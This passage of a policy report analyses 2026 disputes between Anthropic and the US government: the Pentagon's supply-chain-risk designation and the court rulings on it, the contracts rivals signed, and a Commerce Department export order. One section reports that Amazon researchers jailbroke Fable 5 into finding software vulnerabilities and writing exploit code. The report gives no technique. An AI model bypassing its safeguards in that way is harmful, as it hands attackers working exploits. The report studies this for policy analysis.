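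The two courts can both be right about the definitions, since the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252 and held only that the 2018 act is broader. On the First Amendment, they drew opposite conclusions from the same events. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the majority's argument. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract in July 2025. Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons in January 2026, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. The Pentagon acted only after he rejected the "all lawful uses" clause, so the majority concluded that it was responding to the refusal rather than the advocacy.

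The timing does not show whether the government designated Anthropic because of its restrictions or its advocacy, since both existed long before February 2026 and the company's final refusal was itself a public statement. The documents are more informative, but they support both explanations. Hegseth's post repeated the demand for unrestricted access and attacked the company's rhetoric, and Michael listed both the contract terms and the press coverage as reasons. Lin also relied on a government concession that supports her view. The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract allowed, which implies that accepting the clause would not have removed the supposed risk.

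### Judge Henderson's dissent and the rehearing petition

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the 2018 act and did not decide the constitutional questions. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and concluded that it covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not mean to include a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

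The text gives some support to each reading. Congress put "maliciously" before one item in the list and not before "manipulate", which supports the majority's reading. But "otherwise manipulate" is a catch-all at the end of a list of hostile acts, and judges often interpret such phrases in light of the examples that precede them. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the legislative history also supports a narrower reading than the majority's, which drew on a dictionary.

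Henderson also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". CCIA quotes her as saying that, under the majority's reading, a contractor poses a risk if it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon finds unreasonable.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that the ruling conflicts with Supreme Court precedent, the circuit's own earlier rulings and Lin's judgment.

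The court had apparently not ruled on the petition by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings in favour of the executive. Krumins (2026) also lists the case as ongoing in November in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The designation under the 2018 act stays in force unless the full court or the Supreme Court intervenes.

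### How far the government stopped using Claude

Civilian agencies acted within days of Trump's order. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the day he issued it, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The agency that oversees the nuclear weapons stockpile told Anthropic to stop work. Anthropic's deal to supply civilian agencies for a dollar each had not made them dependent enough to resist the order or ask for much time to comply.

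The Pentagon gave itself 180 days. The difference between a week and six months roughly indicates how much more deeply it had embedded Claude, although the longer deadline may also reflect how slowly military systems change in general.

It is less clear how much of Claude the Pentagon then removed. Lin's March order did not require it to keep using Claude and let it change suppliers by lawful means. The designation under the 2018 act also remained in force. Yet the government's lawyers later argued that Anthropic had suffered little, partly because agencies had not yet terminated its federal contracts. In late August Lin still referred to Anthropic tools "currently in use" at the Pentagon, though she may have been describing the situation when the two sides filed their evidence. She ruled five days before the Pentagon's deadline, so her ruling does not show whether the Pentagon met it.

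Contractors bore some of the cost of switching. Their trade associations told Lin that the orders had ended contracts, frozen partnerships and disrupted work, and that some members had to re-engineer products they sold to the government. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely (Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*). A cautious contractor may therefore drop Claude even where the designation does not apply.

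Anthropic heard from more than a hundred worried business customers, and some investors raised similar concerns. It estimated that the full set of restrictions would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50% to 100%. But Lin suspended most of the restrictions after four weeks, so this figure is a forecast rather than a measured loss.

The government pointed to news reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing, and to a rise in its valuation. Lin gave these gains little weight because they came after she had suspended the restrictions. The growth suggests that the dispute had not driven away most of Anthropic's customers, but it does not show that the refusal attracted new ones, since a developer with a popular product might have grown at least as fast without the dispute.

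### The March email and the Mythos model

On 2 March, Michael described Anthropic as a hostile company. The next day, Hegseth formally declared it a threat to national security. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract. "I think we are very close here," he wrote, adding that he was running out of time. He appears to have attached new contract language.

Lin took the email as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage. It is also consistent with the view that the designation was a negotiating tactic, meant to make refusal more damaging to Anthropic while a deal was still possible. The email does not show how the two sides proposed to settle their disagreement over the red lines, or which side had changed its position.

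Anthropic's new model, Mythos, soon gave the government another reason to talk to the company. On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a programme to use Mythos for defensive cybersecurity. It had briefed senior officials at several agencies beforehand and later gave government partners access. On 17 April Amodei met senior White House officials and discussed opportunities to work together. According to news reports cited by Lin, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, which was defending its designation of Anthropic in court at the time.

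Anthropic again had something the government wanted. A state can replace last year's model more easily than it can do without a new one that other developers cannot yet match. But Lin had suspended Trump's order twelve days before the announcement, which also made it easier for civilian agencies to deal with the company, so Mythos may not fully explain Anthropic's improved position.

There is little sign that the renewed interest helped Anthropic's conditions. The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation in June, after the White House meeting. Anthropic also committed substantial resources to securing critical software at no cost to national security customers, which may have earned goodwill but was not a concession from the government. The two red lines barely matter in defensive cybersecurity, so officials could welcome Mythos there without accepting any limit on weapons or surveillance. Any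 leverage the new model gave Anthropic was enough to restart talks but not to get the designation lifted.

### Choosing a supplier and punishing one

Supporters of the designation reply that a customer may always choose its suppliers. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, made a version of this argument in response to Lin's ruling. "A company may criticize the government and decline its business," he wrote, but he thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential AI supplier reserves control over lawful military uses (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*).

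Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose its AI supplier, and her ruling does not require it to buy Claude. Anthropic had not claimed a right to the contract and had offered to help the Pentagon move off Claude. The law blog Notice & Comment likewise distinguishes winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement from designating the company a national security risk.

In the bargaining formula, a supplier whose contract the state declines to renew loses its gains from that deal but keeps its outside option, *s*. Punishment reduces *s* by damaging the supplier's business with other people. Every 10 that the state takes off *s* lowers what the supplier can expect from a new deal by 5. Trump's order to unrelated agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors' private dealings were punishments in this sense, but a Pentagon decision to let the 2025 agreement expire would not have been.

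The government may not cancel a contract merely to silence a critic, even if it could cancel the same contract for a legitimate reason. When Lin asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional, the government's lawyer would not give a yes or no answer.

The designation under the 2018 act lies between these cases. It covers work for the Pentagon, but under other companies' contracts as well as Anthropic's own. There is a practical reason to include other companies, since Claude entered the Pentagon through Amazon and Palantir, and refusing to buy directly from Anthropic might have left it in other companies' products. Lin noted that this argument does not appear in Michael's memorandum and that ordinary procurement rules already provide ways to restrict subcontractors. The Pentagon could also ask contractors to use a different model without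 calling Anthropic a danger to national security.

The exclusion showed later suppliers that the Pentagon was willing to break with a developer whose model it valued. It is weaker evidence that the Pentagon could do so easily, given the six-month transition, the threats about cooperation and the email the day after the designation. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, announced within hours of the break, made it easier for the Pentagon to leave.

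A lawful power to exclude suppliers affects even companies it is never used against. Suppose, with invented numbers, that giving up its conditions would cost a developer 20 and that its Pentagon contract is worth 5. If the Pentagon can only decline to renew, refusing costs the developer 5, so it keeps its conditions. Now suppose the Pentagon can also impose a designation that costs the developer another 30 if the courts uphold it. If the developer puts the chance of that at 25%, refusing has an expected cost of 12.5, and it still refuses. If a court ruling raises the chance to 75%, the expected cost rises to 27.5, so the developer gives in and the Pentagon gets its terms without using the designation.

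The September ruling probably moved suppliers in this direction, but how far depends on what a designation can lawfully do. The power that survived is much narrower than the one Hegseth claimed on 27 February, and it does little harm to a developer with few defence customers. If a state uses the power freely, fewer companies may be willing to build products for it, as is usual with hold-up. Even without the power, the Pentagon could insist on "any lawful use" in every contract and buy only from companies that agreed. Where several developers offer similar models, that policy alone would weaken the conditions each could set.

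The ruling is least favorable to limits trained into the model, which are the hardest for the state to remove, because the majority relied on Anthropic's ability to train refusals into Claude. A developer whose limits exist only in a contract could argue more plausibly that it is not manipulating the product, but the Pentagon can remove those limits with a signature.

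## OpenAI, Google and xAI: what rivals agreed to

In February 2026 Claude was the only AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks. Defence officials admitted it would be very difficult to replace, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). On 10 September Emil Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other companies' models and would finish by the end of the month. Work on Palantir's software had moved months earlier, as Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

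The Pentagon therefore slightly overran its 1 September deadline. Michael, who had an interest in defending the break, said the change had "been great" and that users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Claude. The difficulty of replacing Claude delayed the Pentagon's departure by only about seven months. The Pentagon could leave because OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted the "all lawful uses" term that Anthropic refused.

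### What each company accepted

The Pentagon's AI office gave contracts to all four developers in July 2025 (CDAO, 2025). The Intercept later sued for the contracts and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes companies that agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting" and to exchange information with the department. So by early 2026 the Pentagon already had working relationships with Anthropic's competitors.

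xAI was the first of them to accept the clause for classified work. A defence official confirmed its agreement on 23 February, the day before Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum. OpenAI announced its own deal on the night of 27 February, a few hours after Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Google followed on 27 April by amending its existing contract, according to Tom's Hardware.

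| | xAI | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "All lawful use" | "All lawful purposes", with some stated limits | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Autonomous weapons | No published limit | The model will not independently direct them where law or policy requires human control | The model "should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight |
| Domestic surveillance | No published limit | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data | The model "should not be used for" mass surveillance |
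| Control of safety systems | Unknown | OpenAI keeps "full discretion" | Google adjusts them at the government's request |

OpenAI has published part of its contract, Google's terms come from press reports, and xAI has said almost nothing about its own. Google's limits appear weaker than OpenAI's. Experts interviewed for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) said that phrases such as "should not be used for" impose no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, the legal researcher who had studied the Defense Production Act, added that Google would have to remove any technical safeguard that blocked something lawful.

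On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on classified networks for "lawful operational use". The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX was on the list because it had absorbed xAI, which developed Grok. Using Grok made the Pentagon less dependent on Anthropic but more dependent on SpaceX, which it already struggled to replace.

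Accepting the clause did not immediately put a company's model into use. GenAI.mil, the platform for unclassified work, opened in December 2025 with only Google's Gemini. The Pentagon planned to add Grok in early 2026, according to a press release quoted by The Blaze, but Grok and ChatGPT did not join until 31 August, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Reports in February that both were already available on unclassified systems may refer to other platforms.

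### How the deals changed the Pentagon's outside option

The Pentagon had fewer frontier models to choose from than the list of eight companies suggests. Amazon Web Services and Oracle mainly sell cloud computing, and Nvidia mainly sells chips. Reflection had not publicly released any model, as Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out in a July letter to Hegseth (Warren (2026)). For work that needs a frontier model, the Pentagon had gained three main alternatives to Claude.

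Three suppliers may be enough if their models are similar. Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue in *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* that the top models have become almost interchangeable. Users prefer a company's best model to the second-best or tenth-best only about six times out of ten. The Pentagon also had dozens of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so it could have continued without any large supplier's consent. However, these comparisons measure general users' preferences, and a model that people like in conversation may perform badly in a classified military system.

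The timing of OpenAI's deal mattered as much as its terms. The Pentagon already had a framework with OpenAI when Anthropic's deadline passed, and it gave Anthropic no more time, according to a New York Times account quoted in thezvi's *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*. OpenAI says it wanted to calm the dispute and asked the Pentagon to offer all developers the same terms. But whatever OpenAI intended, the Pentagon would have found it harder to break with Anthropic without a substitute ready.

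One developer's agreement also reduces what the others can achieve by refusing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer values a contract at 10, puts the harm from certain military uses at 20, and would give up another 4 to avoid taking part in them. If nobody else will supply the Pentagon, the drawbacks of signing total 24, so the developer refuses. Once a rival with an equally good model has signed, the harm of 20 will occur whether or not the developer signs. The only remaining drawback is the 4 for taking part, so the developer signs too, although it dislikes those uses as much as before.

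By April, Google could answer its critics by pointing to the other companies that had accepted the same terms, as Nolan notes. That argument is weaker when a rival's model is worse, because refusing still denies the Pentagon a better one. Experts had doubted Grok's reliability, according to thezvi, so OpenAI's agreement probably weakened Anthropic's position more than xAI's did.

Warren quotes a New York Times report that Pentagon officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to accept "any lawful use". She asked Hegseth whether the Pentagon had offered any of the eight companies narrower terms than it had offered Anthropic. She also asked for the full contracts, which the Pentagon had not given Congress.

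### OpenAI's limits on weapons and surveillance

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out three red lines. The company would not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI said its contract had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's.

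The clause on weapons adds little to existing rules. It bars the model from directing autonomous weapons by itself only where a law, a regulation or "Department policy" requires a human to stay in control. Warren notes in her letter that no law bans lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive requires only that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Pentagon could rewrite that directive.

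OpenAI responds that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when the parties signed, so a later change would not loosen it. The published text only partly supports this. It cites the January 2023 version of the directive in a sentence about testing weapons, but the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. A court might still read the two together, and the unpublished parts of the contract may settle the question.

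The first version of the surveillance clause had a larger gap. It barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information and required the Pentagon to follow existing surveillance law. But agencies may lawfully buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2026). The clause therefore did not rule out the detailed profiles of Americans that Dario Amodei had warned about. Anthropic's talks had reportedly collapsed over this kind of bulk analysis.

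After a public backlash, Sam Altman asked Michael to rework the contract. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that they agreed on new language within three days of the original announcement but had not yet formally signed it. The amended text bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system to surveil Americans at home. It adds that the Pentagon understands this to rule out deliberate tracking or monitoring with commercially acquired data.

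This amendment seems to go beyond existing law, because it restricts a use of purchased data that the law allows. Bullock also thought OpenAI had obtained some contractual guarantee on domestic surveillance that Google had not. But he warned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract, and that other clauses could undermine the guarantee.

Critics focused on the words "intentionally" and "deliberately". When American agencies pick up Americans' messages while targeting foreigners, they call this "incidental" collection. A former Pentagon official called the word "intentional" a "get out of jail free card" in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026). Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would count building dossiers on citizens from existing databases as surveillance. Carson co-founded a political group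 that Anthropic partly funds, but his objection is about the wording and does not depend on trusting him.

OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. Neither of the two published amendments contains this promise. Carson did not believe it was in the contract, and Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's national security chief, said she would want to work with the agency if the right safeguards were in place. The two sides may therefore expect to renegotiate the exclusion.

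### What OpenAI can enforce

OpenAI's better defence is that it has protections beyond the contract's wording. It runs its models in the cloud and controls the "safety stack", the software and other safeguards between the model and its users. It can update the classifiers that flag prohibited requests. Its security-cleared engineers and safety researchers work with the government, and it can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms. Anthropic, by contrast, delivered copies of Claude that it could not observe or shut off.

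On paper, OpenAI kept a monitored condition as well as a contractual one. Altman told staff that the Pentagon would not force a model to perform a task it refused, according to thezvi. He also told them that Hegseth would have the final say over how the Pentagon used the technology, The Intercept reported, citing CNBC. Both statements can be true if Hegseth chooses the tasks and OpenAI's software can still block some of them. But a classifier that blocks one request does not stop an officer from rewording it or sending it to Grok.

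OpenAI argues that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons, because such weapons would need a copy of the model on the device. A Google researcher told Nolan that current language models are too large and slow to run inside a drone. But American forces already guide some attack drones over Starlink, so a weapon with a fast enough connection could in principle take instructions from a model in a data centre.

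The arrangement is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. Michael had warned that Anthropic might change Claude during an operation, which it had no means of doing. The Pentagon signed with OpenAI even though OpenAI openly kept the ability to change its safety software while the Pentagon was using the model. The Pentagon evidently could accept technical control by a supplier that agreed to "all lawful purposes", which suggests that its main objection to Anthropic was about who made the final decision on permitted uses.

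The Pentagon did try to limit refusals, however. In a contract document released to The Intercept, it asks OpenAI for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was an early draft and that the Pentagon removed the phrase after OpenAI rejected it. Whether the document was a draft remains unclear, according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). The Intercept had requested only final documents, and a separate document shows that both sides agreed on 6 February to a contract version with the same number as the released one. A government lawyer confirmed that the released document was final, then withdrew the confirmation within hours.

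If OpenAI is right that the final contract does not require it to minimise refusals, it won an important concession, because that duty would conflict with its control of the safety stack. If the contract does include the clause, OpenAI has much less control than it says. Either way, the Pentagon wanted fewer refusals before it broke with Anthropic.

The EFF, a digital rights group, considers it naive to expect secret agreements and technical assurances to restrain surveillance agencies. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* concludes that OpenAI gave the Pentagon what it wanted and that only Congress can set effective limits. These criticisms are strongest on the published clauses and harder to apply to the safety stack, because outsiders have no evidence of how often it blocks military requests or whether the Pentagon has asked OpenAI to loosen it.

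### Earlier limits that companies dropped themselves

OpenAI and Google had already relaxed their rules on military work, and there is no public evidence that the government ordered them to. Google had restricted such work in 2018, after employees protested against its role in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. It decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

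Google left the programme and adopted stricter rules even though the Pentagon was using its work at the time. The programme continued after Google left, and by 2026 Palantir was supplying software for it. That software had run on Claude until the Pentagon replaced it.

OpenAI once banned all military use of its technology. It removed the general ban in January 2024 and later agreed to supply Anduril, an American weapons maker. The Pentagon already had access to OpenAI's technology through a Microsoft service with different policies, according to TechRadar. Some military use may therefore have come before the change. But there is no sign that the Pentagon depended on OpenAI then, and OpenAI's own $200 million contract came about eighteen months after the ban was removed.

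Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. It won a Pentagon contract for frontier AI in July, and Gemini became available on GenAI.mil in December. Google had therefore loosened its terms before the military began using Gemini widely.

A company can still choose which products to build, even after it gives up any veto over how the government uses its general-purpose ones. In February 2026, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware. Two months later, it agreed to let the government use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose".

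### Employee letters and resignations

The Maven protest remains the employees' clearest success. Thousands signed a petition, several resigned, and Google gave up the contract. Google then made a written pledge, which it kept in place for almost seven years.

Employees had less effect on Google in 2026. Hours before the press reported the company's Pentagon deal, more than 560 of them published a letter urging chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified work (The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*). The letter eventually gathered about a thousand signatures. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said he had spent two months trying to stop the agreement and called the result "shameful". Google told staff it was proud to work with the military and kept the deal.

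Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened employees and that the company had closed many of the internal mailing lists they once used to organise. She said managers also hope AI will replace some engineers, which gives them less reason to fear a threat to resign. A DeepMind researcher added that many colleagues did not know about the deal because Google had never clearly announced it internally.

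OpenAI's critics achieved more. Employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Altman admitted that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy" and obtained the new surveillance language. Customers and outside lawyers were also complaining, so employees were not solely responsible for the change. OpenAI also had unusual bargaining power that weekend, because the Pentagon had just excluded the only developer already working on its classified networks.

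### Concession before entry or erosion after it

OpenAI, Google and xAI mostly made their concessions before their models were embedded. OpenAI dropped its military ban, and Google its weapons pledge, before either had a large direct contract to supply frontier models to the Pentagon. xAI and OpenAI accepted "all lawful" uses for classified networks when Claude was the only model there. The obsolescing bargain, in which a developer gets its model embedded under strict conditions and then loses them, does not explain these concessions, because the companies made them in order to enter.

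Google's agreement in April is the hardest to classify. Gemini was the only commercial model on GenAI.mil, an unclassified platform that more than 1.3 million people had used in its first five months, so under Vernon's theory a renegotiation at that point might look like hold-up. But Google was seeking access to classified networks, where it had no position to lose, and OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms. Google's success on GenAI.mil did not win it stronger limits than OpenAI's.

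Competition explains this pattern better than sunk costs do, though it was probably not the only cause. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI companies and found that they considered the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its cumbersome contracts. OpenAI also said that the military needed strong AI models. By April Google had seen the Pentagon punish Anthropic, and Nolan reports that Google could defend its agreement by citing the legal and business risks of refusal. Fear of a similar designation may have influenced the companies that signed later, but it cannot explain xAI's decision, which came before Hegseth's order.

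In the only renegotiation the public could follow, OpenAI obtained a stricter surveillance clause within days of the announcement, before the Pentagon had come to rely on its models for classified work. This is evidence that a supplier can win better terms when the customer urgently needs a replacement, but not that it can keep them. OpenAI's original agreement was due to run for two years from the summer of 2025. If the Pentagon asks for fewer refusals or a smaller role for OpenAI's staff in renewal talks, OpenAI will face the kind of demand Vernon predicted, with Google and xAI already on the same networks.

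## The June 2026 export order and proposals to nationalize AI developers

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic switched off its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all users worldwide, three days after releasing them. The US Commerce Department had just ordered the company to get a licence before letting any foreign person use either model. The department was acting as a regulator, and its power came from its jurisdiction over an American company. It would have had the same power if Anthropic had never sold the government anything.

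### The order and the shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable to the public with safeguards that block dangerous cybersecurity requests. It gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

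Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on 11 June. Accounts of the next day differ. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration reluctantly imposed the controls after Dario Amodei refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that officials gave the company 90 minutes to pull the model and had not previously mentioned a national security threat. The main disagreement seems to have been over how serious the jailbreak was, since Amodei reportedly argued in calls with officials that it was narrow.

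Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, threatened Anthropic with criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed the order but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for Americans too. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its other models would stay available.

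Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately, without the usual public consultation. The legal site Lawfare found at least a plausible legal basis for this order, unlike the supply chain risk designation. But the department was stretching its powers. The law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. One of the rules Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, yet the order applied to all foreigners everywhere. Semafor had reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the jailbreak, but it could not establish what evidence they had.

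Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether the department had followed the consultation process in the export control statute (Office of Representative Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law did not require such a review (S&P Global, 2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but the department withdrew it after 18 days, leaving the courts little time to review it.

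### Why the order had such force

The obsolescing bargain does not explain the timing of this order, because Fable had been on sale for only three days. The money Anthropic had spent training the model was a sunk cost of a kind, but Anthropic could recover it from customers almost anywhere, which had protected the company against the Pentagon.

The export order threatened the protection that a developer gets from having other customers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer earns 2 from its government and 98 from everyone else. The government can take away only the 2 by ceasing to buy, but as a regulator it can also block foreign sales. If the developer cannot tell foreigners from citizens, it then loses all 100 until it can. In the bargaining formula, the developer's outside option, *s*, comes mostly from its other customers, and its home government can reduce *s* without buying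 anything.

The short life of AI models made the shutdown more costly. Schneier and Sanders point out in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that frontier models lose their value within months. A copper mine that closes for 18 days still has its ore, but a model that would have sold well for 180 days loses a tenth of its useful life. This gave Anthropic a reason to settle quickly even if it expected to win in court.

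The administration may have been punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon. Pete Hegseth wrote during the shutdown that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon was right to expel the company. Sacks denied any connection, and Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, could not tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution about security. An official told Axios that any future model as capable as Mythos would also have to go through the government before release. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to approved partners at the government's request, which suggests a policy extending beyond Anthropic. But the government asked OpenAI to hold back its model before release, while it made Anthropic withdraw one that people were already using.

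### How access returned

The Commerce Department restored access in two steps, beginning with American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody outside Anthropic | Listed American organisations, including their foreign staff |
| 1 July | Public again | Listed American organisations, with talks continuing over other partners |

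Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June in return for three commitments. Anthropic would look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, observes that he set no criteria for reimposing it and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

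According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic promised government partners earlier access to test its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing capacity to help them. Some of this continued nearly two years of joint testing, so not all of it was a new concession.

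Anthropic gave ground on whether the jailbreak mattered by blocking the technique and accepting the extra false alarms, although it maintained that the technique exposed only routine defensive work. In its tests, eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. It conceded less on the principle of government control, because it had already said that the government should be able to stop unsafe releases. It had called for this to happen through a transparent process set by statute, but it got its models back without one.

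The published commitments do not include the two red lines from the Pentagon dispute. The Commerce Department wanted Fable to refuse more requests, whereas the Pentagon had wanted Claude to refuse fewer. A state with power over a developer can therefore tighten safety conditions as well as remove them, depending on which agency uses the power and for what purpose.

Anthropic's customers may have helped end the shutdown. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders, from companies including Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter against the controls. Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the restriction was difficult to sustain while comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere. If so, rival models strengthened Anthropic's position because banning one company's model gave the Commerce Department little extra security, whereas in February they had weakened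 it by letting the Pentagon replace Anthropic. But Anthropic also met the department's demands during the same weeks, so it is unclear how much its customers' complaints mattered.

### States that host no frontier developer

Foreign governments had less influence. Britain pressed the White House for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* (2026). Chandler's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* (2026) reports that the European Union was also lobbying. On 1 July, after Fable had returned, a European Commission spokesman still hoped for talks that would give the EU access to Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

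British politicians said that hospitals, companies and researchers had lost a tool they were using. The immediate damage was probably limited, since nobody could have built much on Fable in three days and Anthropic's older models still worked. The loss of Mythos was more serious for cybersecurity teams, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that it set back allies' cyber capabilities. A similar order against a model that a health service had used for three years would do far more harm.

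Such states are in almost the opposite position to the one Vernon described. Chile could threaten to take the mine because it was on Chilean territory. A state that reaches a model over the internet has nothing of the developer's to seize, and its switching costs rise with every system it builds around the model. It also depends on the developer's home government, which can cut off service even when the developer wants to continue. Ukraine was in this position when limits on its use of Starlink appeared to come from both Elon Musk and the White House. At the G7 summit in June, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of the risk of relying on a single provider for critical infrastructure.

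Building a national frontier model would remove the dependence, but few states can afford to. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. The cost of training a leading model is multiplied by 2 to 3.5 each year, so a state that could just afford one today would need 8 to 43 times as much money three years from now. Britain's fund for home-grown developers is £500 million.

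Woodward and Rogoyski recommend cheaper protections, including running models on domestic computers, pooling resources with other countries and negotiating guarantees of access. A guarantee from Washington would have the same weakness as Chile's promises to the copper companies, because the government that gave it could later break it. The EU had some leverage because it had just joined an American-led effort to secure supplies of chips and minerals, but this had not yet brought it access to Mythos.

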